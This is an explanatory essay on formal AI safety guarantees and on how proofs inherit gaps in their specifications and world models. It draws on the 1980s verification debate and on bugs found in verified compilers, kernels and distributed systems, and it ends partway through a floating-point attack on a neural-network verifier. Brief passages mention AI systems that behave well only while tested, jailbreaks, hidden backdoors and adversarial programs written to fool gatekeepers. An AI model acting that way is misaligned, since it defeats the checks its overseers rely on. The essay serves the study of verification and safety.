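# Whether formal AI safety guarantees inherit the gaps in their specifications and world models

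## What a formal safety guarantee states

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Hardware and software engineers have practised it for decades, mostly on small critical parts of larger systems, because the proofs took experts years to write. Some AI researchers now want to extend it to AI. Under their proposals, known as guaranteed safe AI, an AI system could run a power grid or drive a car only with a mathematical guarantee that it stays within agreed limits of risk.

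Formal safety guarantees are appealing because a proof can cover situations nobody has tried. The standing objection is that the proof applies only within a mathematical description of the world, so it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out. Judging this dispute requires knowing fairly exactly what such a guarantee contains.

A *specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *proof* derives the specification from the world model and a description of the system, with each step following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the proof or, if no proof is available, computes a bound on how likely the system is to violate the specification in the world model.

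### Proofs and tests

A test runs the system once and checks the result. Adding 4 and 6 to get 10, for example, tests the claim that two even numbers have an even sum, but only for that pair. Any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. This proves the claim for every pair. Proofs about programs and machines work the same way. Such a proof uses a symbol in place of a particular input, relies only on the facts the model supplies about that input, and shows that the conclusion follows.

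Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a case of realistic size, carried out jointly with the startup Theorem. The project started with fuzz tests, which feed machine-generated inputs to a program to try to crash it, and turned them into theorems. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 239 test entry points in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them. According to OpenNET's Russian-language news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при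 помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

These theorems cover a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor (an open chip design), with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed memory budget. They don't establish whether the same libraries have bugs elsewhere. Formal results normally come with such conditions, so the phrase *formally verified* is incomplete without "against this specification, in this model". The programmer Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by the phrase. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the condition when it says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

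The verifier is the least worrying part. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, and the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. An unreliable AI can therefore safely write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if the AI produces nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. As people hand more proof-writing to machines, more of the remaining risk lies in what the checker takes as given. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government research programme on AI-enabled verification, Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

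Proponents of formal guarantees find testing insufficient partly because testers miss things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. The deeper problem is that test results carry over to deployment only if deployment resembles the tests. An AI system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. A powerful system may also change the world it enters, as Ammann, a co-author of the paper, says in The Cognitive Revolution interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of inferring a failure rate below one per million miles from a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention. The inference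 no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. It is a little too optimistic even without that change, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of a clean first million, and 95% confidence supports only a rate below about three per million. Dalrymple and colleagues take civil engineering as their model for a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

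### The 2024 definition

The seventeen authors of that paper, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published it in May 2024 to give a common definition to several research programmes that had been converging. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. There may be several models or specifications, or a probability distribution over them. Three conditions apply:

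1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model includes all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximates them conservatively, which means that it allows more than can really happen.

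A formal safety guarantee does not require anyone to understand the AI system itself, so it may cover a neural network that no human can interpret. The world model is separate from any model of the world the AI may have learned, and the verifier can check the system's outputs one at a time, letting through only those that pass.

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Returning a set lets the modeller represent uncertainty without assigning a probability to it. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that the policy stays safe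 in that model. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in some permissible set.

The real world is not in this list of objects. ψ takes a policy and a model, and V computes ψ. The only link to the actual warehouse or power grid is the third condition, which V cannot check because that would mean comparing m with something outside the mathematics. Somebody has to assert, based on physics, measurement or experience, that the model fits the world, and somebody also has to assert that ψ fits what people want. Such claims, which the guarantee needs but the proof does not supply, are *bridging assumptions*. The third condition requires overapproximation only where feasible, and only for effects relevant to the specification, so a narrow specification makes it easy to meet.

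The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every course of events the model allows. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the verifier computes a bound of one in a million, the true probability in the model is no higher than that. A weaker form is an estimate that would converge on the right bound if the computation ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are at level 1, and automated searches for failures, including ones that inspect the system's internal states, go up to level 5. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 are also guaranteed to cover every input eventually. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 is a sound bound, with a proof of zero failure probability as a special case, and level 10 also requires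 the proof to be short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher.

This remains a goal for AI in general and has been achieved only in some cases. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from June 2025, judged that current methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general models. In 2024, the British programme that Ammann directs set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. By 2026 it had concluded that timely international agreement was less likely, and it moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, with an initial focus on cybersecurity applications.

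### A warehouse cart

A small example shows every part of a guarantee at once. An AI planner chooses the route for a cart carrying goods through a warehouse. A simple rule between the planner and the wheels makes the cart brake to a standstill when its sensor detects an obstacle ahead, whatever the planner outputs. Verification research covers this kind of obstacle avoidance, for example in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), but the cart here is much simpler than anything in that literature.

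The world model consists of four assumptions. The cart moves at no more than 2 m/s. The obstacle is stationary, and the sensor detects it at a distance of 0.7 m or more. The brakes engage within 0.1 s of detection. The cart then decelerates at 4 m/s² or more until it stops. The specification is that the cart never touches the obstacle while moving.

The proof adds the distances the cart can cover before and during braking. Before the brakes take hold, the cart covers at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. After s seconds of braking, its speed is at most 2 − 4s, so it stops within half a second. The distance it has covered while braking is at most 2s − 2s², which increases until it reaches 0.5 m at s = 0.5. So while the cart is moving, it has covered less than 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m since detection. The obstacle was at least 0.7 m away at detection, so the cart cannot touch it while moving.

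In general, a cart with speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. The two steps cover every speed up to 2 m/s, every reaction time up to 0.1 s, every deceleration of at least 4 m/s² and every detection distance of at least 0.7 m. That is infinitely many combinations, and a test drive covers only one. For this cart, one test would be enough if it combined the highest speed, the longest reaction time, the lowest deceleration and the shortest detection distance. But recognizing this as the worst case requires knowing that stopping distance rises with speed and reaction time and falls with deceleration, which amounts to knowing the proof.

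In the terms of the 2024 definition, the model returns a set of possible decelerations when the cart brakes, ψ is 1 because no member of the set leads to a collision, and the verifier is whoever checks the algebra. For a probabilistic version, suppose the brakes fall short of 4 m/s² on at most one stop in 100,000, with everything else as before. A collision can happen only on such a stop, so its probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per stop.

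The proof assumes that the floor is dry. On a level surface, braking at 4 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.41 between wheels and floor, which dry concrete provides but a wet or greasy floor may not. The proof also assumes that obstacles stay still and that a working sensor detects every one in time, including glass doors and pallets lying flat. A less obvious assumption is that the planner cannot exceed 2 m/s or release the brakes.

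Suppose spilled oil limits the cart's braking to 1.5 m/s². Its stopping distance becomes 0.2 + 4/3, or about 1.53 m, more than twice what the proof allowed for. If it detects a shelf at 0.7 m, it hits the shelf at 1.58 m/s, having lost about a fifth of its speed. The theorem is still true. It has the form "if the cart brakes at 4 m/s² or more, then there is no collision", and the cart cannot meet that condition on oil. The bridging assumption that the model described this floor was false.

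### Three kinds of omission

The *coverage gap* of a test suite or a proof is the set of real situations about which it establishes nothing. For the cart, the gap includes the oily floor and many other situations, which fall outside the coverage for different reasons and would take different work to include.

The model includes braking strength, but the oil reduces it below the assumed lower limit. The repair is to lower that limit to 1.5 m/s² and redo the arithmetic. The cart then needs either a better sensor that ensures detection at 1.54 m or, with the existing sensor, a speed cap of 1.3 m/s, which brings the stopping distance back to just under 0.7 m. The structure of the proof stays the same in both cases. An input of more than 64 MB likewise falls outside the range assumed in the Anthropic proofs.

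The model excludes a pedestrian who walks towards the cart, because it holds the obstacle's position fixed. At 1 m/s the pedestrian covers 0.6 m in the 0.6 s that the cart may take to stop, so the safe detection distance grows from 0.7 to 1.3 m. The modeller has to replace the fixed position with a description of how people move, rather than just change a number. This means deciding how fast people may walk, whether they may run, and whether one may step out from behind a shelf half a metre away. In that last case, no braking rule of this kind can help. The specification also needs to be reviewed, since it permits a person to walk into a cart that has already stopped.

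The model has no variable for the cart's load. Suppose a box lies loose on the cart with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The box starts to slide once the cart brakes harder than about 2.9 m/s², and every emergency stop that the model allows is harder than that. The cart stops short of the obstacle, as proved, but the box keeps moving and may hit the person the cart stopped for. Stronger braking makes this worse, and the model sets no upper limit on braking because none of its variables made one necessary.

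At least on a literal reading, the third condition of the 2024 definition allows this omission, because the condition covers effects relevant to the specification, and this specification concerns contact between the cart and an obstacle. The omission is also the hardest of these to find by reading. A reviewer can see "at least 4 m/s²" and ask about oil, or see "stationary" and ask about pedestrians, but no line of the proof would lead anyone to ask about boxes. A single test stop with a loaded cart might well have revealed the problem.

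## The argument that proofs inherit the gaps of their premises

The proof about the warehouse cart was correct, and a loose box could still hit the person the cart stopped for. Critics of formal guarantees see a general problem in cases like this. Their *inheritance objection* is that a proof has the coverage gaps of the specification and world model it rests on. People turned to proofs because testers can't think of everything, but modellers can't either. The argument has four premises:

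1. A proof shows that the specification holds in the world model.
2. Safety in the real world also requires two bridging assumptions: that the model fits the world, and that the specification fits what people want.
3. Only observation and judgement can support these assumptions, and both are finite.
4. Nobody can list in advance the situations that the model and the specification leave out.

So the coverage problem returns one level up. Instead of inputs that nobody tried, engineers have to worry about conditions that nobody modelled.

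This conclusion can be taken to mean that a proof gains nothing over testing, because the gap in the assumptions is as bad as the gap in the tests. The critics mostly defend a weaker claim, that a proof replaces the gap in the tests with a gap in the assumptions, which may be smaller. Their slogans, though, can sound like the stronger claim.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, gave the best-known recent statement of this argument in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He criticises the combination of world model, specification and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and if they have to do that, he would rather they did threat modelling directly,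 asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety methods, but he objects to over-claiming and to where researchers spend their time.

Andrew Dickson argued in August 2024 that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the world. To prove something about a physical machine, someone must first represent the relevant part of the world in symbols, and Dickson doubts that the natural sciences can supply the rules for doing so any time soon. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers verified that the onboard software of the Mars lander Perseverance would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the descent or about what a defective transistor might do. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about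 80% of the risk.

### The dispute in the 1980s

Computer scientists had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a critique of program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone who offers a precise definition in place of a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Their own objection was that mathematicians read and criticise each other's proofs, but nobody wants to read long, boring proofs about programs. Mechanical proof checkers have since gone a long way towards meeting that objection, but they don't help to show that a definition matches the intuition it replaces.

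Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, put the problem in terms of models and began with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's own radar signals. The officials assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of the program's correctness would have prevented the alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, and whoever wrote the specification would probably not have either.

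Smith pointed out that logicians have an exact theory of how a program relates to a model, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a model relates to the world. A proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to drop the word *correctness*. A small example shows why. A specification asks for a program that takes a number C and returns two numbers A and B whose product is C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1 and proves the new version correct, but it might now return −1 and −14.

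In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further. He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs running on machines, because those are causal systems. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field had promised absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer's published answer narrowed the claim. He distinguished *absolute* verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from *relative* verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. His point, he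 wrote, was that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. This left little disagreement between the two sides. One of the ten, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, took nearly the same position as Smith in a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, where she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

The most useful reply came from the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also in 1989. Barwise agreed with Fetzer about the limits of program verification, but said they are "just the limitations implicit in any applied mathematics". An astronomer who computes an orbit proves a theorem about equations and then trusts that the planet behaves like the equations. Barwise called failing to distinguish a model from the thing it models the *Fallacy of Identification*,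 and found it on both sides of the dispute. He also accidentally showed how easily the environment can be overlooked. He quoted a famous sentence by Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, saying that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. A reader, Richard Dudley, wrote in to point out that the quotation had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment".

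### How well the premises hold up

The premise that a proof shows the specification to hold in the model is close to true by definition, but mistakes are still possible. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, lists a machine that breaks down, a manual that misdescribes it, a faulty compiler and a faulty proof checker. Engineers can verify several of these in turn, and Barwise judged that the models of programs and computers were better than most models scientists use. But a proof may establish very little. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, uses a specification logically equivalent to TRUE to refute the literal claim that verification is impossible. Every program on every machine meets this specification, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but it also gives the simplest example of a *vacuous guarantee*, which is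 true but useless because it forbids nearly all action or rules out nothing that matters.

A proof can establish that a system is safe in the world only if the bridging assumptions are true, although a system can be safe by luck when one of them is false, as when the cart skids on oil with nothing in its way. McCarthy's example is a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification requires the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. This concerns only inputs and outputs, so a mathematician can determine from the program's text whether the program meets it. Another specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots, working aircraft and the absence of aircraft outside the system. McCarthy called the first kind of specification *illocutionary* and the second *perlocutionary*,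 after terms in the philosophy of language that distinguish commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example for AI agents that spend money, in which a recorded payment within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees.

McCarthy proposed a larger theory that included a mathematical account of how pilots and aircraft behave. With it, one could prove that a program that meets the first specification also meets the second. "Pilots obey instructions" would then be part of the model instead of a bridging assumption. However, the larger model needs a bridging assumption of its own because, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out, any formal specification of the world is another model. Mathematics alone can't end this regress, but enlarging the model can still be useful because an engineer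 can stop at an assumption supported by good evidence.

The fit does not have to be perfect, either. Barwise observed that when the world is continuous enough, assumptions that are nearly true lead to conclusions that are nearly true. Suppose the cart's brakes manage 3.9 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. Its stopping distance grows from 0.7 m to about 0.713 m, so the guarantee is false, but in the worst case the cart hits the obstacle at only about 0.3 m/s. This reasoning is less reliable for digital systems, where a single wrong bit can change everything that follows.

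It is also true that only finite evidence supports the bridging assumptions. This is the philosophical problem of induction, illustrated by the fact that no number of past sunrises proves the next one. But some finite evidence is stronger than other finite evidence, which begins to undermine the strong conclusion. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that people expect the sun to rise because they have an elaborate theory that also predicts eclipses, and not merely because it has always risen. Software tests generalise much less well. An experienced motorist can judge from a short drive how a car would handle a steep hill. The software equivalent, Paulson writes, would be a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

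A proof therefore lets engineers concentrate their limited evidence where it supports the most conclusions. An afternoon of braking trials on a warehouse's floors supports a lower limit on deceleration, and the proof extends that limit to every speed, reaction time and detection distance within the stated ranges. The same evidence can also support many proofs. All 239 of Anthropic's theorems about open-source libraries rest on a single model of a processor, so evidence for that model supports every theorem, though an error in it could undermine them all.

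### Situations that nobody can list

The objection depends mainly on the premise that omissions can't be listed in advance. Smith illustrates this with a contract for a refrigerator that specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a maximum of 200 watts, a price and a volume. The contract still permits a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings out projectiles when the door opens. It also makes a good refrigerator look defective if the customer puts a running toaster inside it. Each fix to the contract brings more cases to mind. People cope with such contracts because they interpret them using common sense, a background that a formal specification lacks.

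AI probably makes this worse. A traditional safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, it rests on the claim that engineers have analysed all the hazards. But developers discover what a modern AI system can do only after training it, and they keep discovering more after release. A guarantee that covers only the system's outputs avoids part of this difficulty, since a planner that can only choose a route can do few unexpected things. Such a guarantee doesn't help if the modeller has overlooked an effect of the outputs, for instance that people who read them may believe them.

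Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove that specifications are incomplete. Young treats whether something is harmful as a random variable O, and the specification as another, I. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that I(O; I) < H(O) for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context. By definition, I(O; I) equals H(O) minus H(O | I), the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the specification. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, so the theorem has to assume, in one form or another, that the specification doesn't settle every case. It makes that premise precise but isn't independent evidence for it. An incomplete specification can also be safe,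 since a rule that the cart may never move captures almost nothing of the concept of harm but still prevents the cart from running anyone over.

The premise has two limits. First, some worlds are small. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that nobody can certify a model as complete while the world is open and changing, but allows for certification where both the world and people's intentions have explicit bounds. Smith likewise thought modelling had better prospects in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains. Smith gave warehouse inventories and flight paths into airports as examples, and contrasted them with negotiations between people.

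The argument's other limit is that a model can cover situations nobody has listed. The cart's proof assumes a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², so it covers worn brake pads, a cold morning and a dusty floor, whether or not anyone thought of them, as long as the cart still brakes at that rate or harder. A modeller at Thule could have left open what might cause a radar echo, without naming the moon. The attempt to prove that every alarm means missiles would then have failed, and the failure would have prompted a useful question. But somebody has to decide to leave that particular thing open, and nobody did so for the cart's load.

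### Undecidability and large networks

Some arguments against formal guarantees would apply even to a perfect world model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether an AI assistant's program may run. The requirements are exact: the program must never perform a forbidden action, never let its published output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper knows these requirements and has unlimited time, and its surroundings never change. Even so, no set of approval rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve every program that avoids the forbidden action while approving none that performs it.

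The proof turns any computation into a program that first runs the computation out of sight and then performs the forbidden action if it finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore certify every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. A time limit makes every case decidable in principle, but for some programs a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit.

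Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "computational, not informational", which distinguishes it from the inheritance objection. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could determine whether each such program is safe, but not whether there is oil on the warehouse floor. Undecidability makes a sound gatekeeper less useful because it has to reject or delay some safe programs, while a false world model may lead a gatekeeper to approve something dangerous.

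In practice, the computational obstacle is often mild. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every known violation. The hard cases are mostly ones an adversary would write on purpose, which matters if the AI system is the adversary. Even then, the gatekeeper can use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions takes a similar approach, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some safe ones.

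Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would be irrelevant to the machine that runs the model. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI largely agree, and their verifier checks a network's outputs rather than its weights. This answers the objection about size, but it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the world model, to which the inheritance objection applies.

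### Whether stating the assumptions shrinks the gap

Proponents answer the inheritance objection by arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that formal guarantees don't obviously need more such beliefs, or more doubtful ones, than other methods do. They add that a formal world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so several people can check them.

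The first half of this argument is right as far as it goes. Critics can't reject proofs merely for having assumptions, since testers also assume that deployment will resemble the tests. But this doesn't show that all methods are equally exposed to gaps in their assumptions. Smith observed that a simulation shares the weakness of a proof, because the programmer builds both from a model. If the model omits the moon, so does the simulation. A trial of the loaded cart on the real floor includes the box, the oil and everything else there that day, whether or not anyone knows about it. The trial therefore requires very few assumptions about conditions that day, though applying its results to other days still requires a good many.

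Writing an assumption down can narrow the gap between a formal model and the world, although it does not make the assumption true. Some of this benefit comes before anyone finishes a proof. Smith, who was sceptical of program verification, granted that trying to prove a program correct forces people to spell out their model and often uncovers bugs. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* likewise concludes that formalising can expose assumptions and narrow the gap, but can't certify that the gap is closed.

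Writing down a proof's assumptions lets people check and maintain them after the proof is finished. If the proof assumes "deceleration at least 4 m/s²", the warehouse manager knows to measure the floor, clean up spills or slow the cart down. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, the computer scientist André Platzer distinguishes whether engineers built the system right from whether they built the right system. For progress on the second question, he points to what a colleague, John Rushby, called "deep assumption tracking". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes that the software modules used to build an agent's tools should come with their own guarantees, so that engineers could derive a deployment's assumptions by combining those guarantees instead of establishing them from scratch.

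If nobody does the measuring or the tracking, stating assumptions explicitly only shows the gap. It does not reveal missing variables, such as the cart's load. A long and careful list of assumptions may also make readers think it is complete. This worry led Smith to dislike the word *correctness* and Fetzer to warn about false belief.

Threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, can also leave gaps. A list of things that could go wrong is finite, like a list of modelling assumptions, and the people who write it can overlook the same things. However, it takes less work and makes people look for omissions directly, whereas a modeller may spend most of their effort working out consequences. His preference makes sense where the assumptions are the doubtful part and their consequences are easy to see, but less so for a program with more possible inputs than anyone could test.

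### What a proof gains over testing

Let T be the set of real situations that testers have tried, and M the set of real situations in which the model's assumptions hold. If the specification is right, the tests establish safety on T and the proof establishes it on M. The proof adds no coverage only if M lies entirely inside T, meaning testers have already tried every situation that satisfies the assumptions. Nobody can do that for all the speeds and distances of the cart, or for every input under 64 MB. As a claim about coverage, the strong conclusion is therefore false for any model that fits a useful range of real situations.

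A defender of the strong conclusion could answer that what matters is how many accidents a proof prevents, rather than how many situations it covers. If nearly all the danger lies outside M, then covering M completely changes little. Leveson's column supports this with the claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". However, the claim concerns a particular record, much of it from industries that already review and test their code heavily. A proof can address more of the danger where programmers have been less thorough or the inputs are more hostile. Claude found hundreds of bugs in libraries that people had already fuzzed. On Dickson's figures for Mars missions, perfect software would remove about a fifth of the risk. How much the gap shrinks depends on the system and can't be determined from the four premises alone.

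T is also outside M, because a test stop with a loaded cart falls outside the model's assumptions. The engineers behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of all its functions, still test it for similar reasons. Paulson asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what remained to test. Klein's list includes code the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and the kernel's behaviour together with other software. He also lists tests of verified code, to confirm that the interface the team proved correct is the one they meant to build.

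## Verified systems that failed outside their assumptions

Two research groups have systematically searched verified software for bugs. Their results help show whether a proof shrinks the coverage gap or only moves it.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers, which translate C code into processor instructions. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. The group reported more than 325 bugs in three years. One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that most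 of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, even when messages arrive late or servers crash. The developers had proved their implementations correct. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. None of these was an error in the protocols, although they looked specifically for such errors.

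### Bugs around the proof

In C, the expression −1 <= (1 && x) is always true, because 1 && x is either 0 or 1. The verified compiler CompCert 1.6 compiled a function containing this expression so that it evaluated to false, and gave no warning. Yang and colleagues found this bug and five like it in the compiler's front end, which reads the source code. The proof did not yet cover the front end. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to some of that code.

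Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems involved the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The proofs assumed that this layer behaved in certain ways, and it didn't:

- Verdi's server expected a single read from the network to return a client's whole request. When only part of the request had arrived, the server crashed.
- Verdi's server erased its old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data.
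- A client of Verdi could smuggle a second command into a request by including a line break.
- Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the program searching for proofs crashed, because it stopped reading the output before it reached the error message. The IronFleet package also contained incompatible libraries that made this program crash. With both bugs present, every program passed verification, including one that asserted an obviously false statement.

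The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The system did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this feature, it still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included it. In Chapar, an example program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it. By mistake it checked for the post, which it had just found, so the check could never fail and guaranteed nothing about the photo.

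### What the models left out

Some faults occurred in the proved code itself. When a Verdi server fell behind, the leader ran a function that came from verified code to list the entries the server had missed. The function called itself once per entry, using more stack memory each time. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. The lagging server could then crash each new leader and eventually bring down the whole service.

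The theorem was still true after the crash. The proof had no variable for this memory, just as the proof about the warehouse cart had none for its load. Verdi's developers had also proved only that the servers never give wrong results, and a crashed server gives no results.

CompCert had a similar gap in its model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field that can't hold a number below −32,768, but the compiler sometimes put −44,432 there. The model omitted the limit because the developer relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range numbers. The assembler did reject them, so this bridging assumption was true and nobody got a faulty program. Regehr, one of the study's co-authors, later returned to testing CompCert and noted that confidence in it depends, among other things, on whether its formal descriptions of the x86 processor and of C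 are right. Comparing its output with that of other compilers can test it without first settling those questions.

The original 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel also assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the processor were correct. Yang and colleagues warned that a faulty C compiler could undermine the result, and the seL4 team later addressed this for some processors by checking the compiled code directly. The processor was harder to deal with. A later proof shows that the kernel prevents one program from learning another's data, but it covers only the channels in its model, which leaves out how long operations take.

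In January 2018, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which exploit this kind of timing. Processors save time by executing some instructions before determining whether they are needed. They discard the results of unneeded instructions, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can recover secrets by measuring which data loads quickly. On affected processors, such attacks could bypass a kernel's isolation even if the kernel's code was flawless. The attacks didn't refute seL4's theorems, which had never covered timing. The developers had stated this exclusion, so users could know they needed other protection.

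### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Neural networks are the case closest to AI. People who verify image classifiers often try to prove that small changes to an image can't change the network's answer. For a particular image, the specification might allow every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a verifier called MIPVerify, which treats the network's calculations as exact. Real computers round after almost every step, and different software rounds differently. The attack had three steps:

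1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just confirm that the network is robust around it. If the image were darker by about one part in ten million, the verifier would no longer confirm this.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments to the changed image until rounding errors push the network over the boundary.

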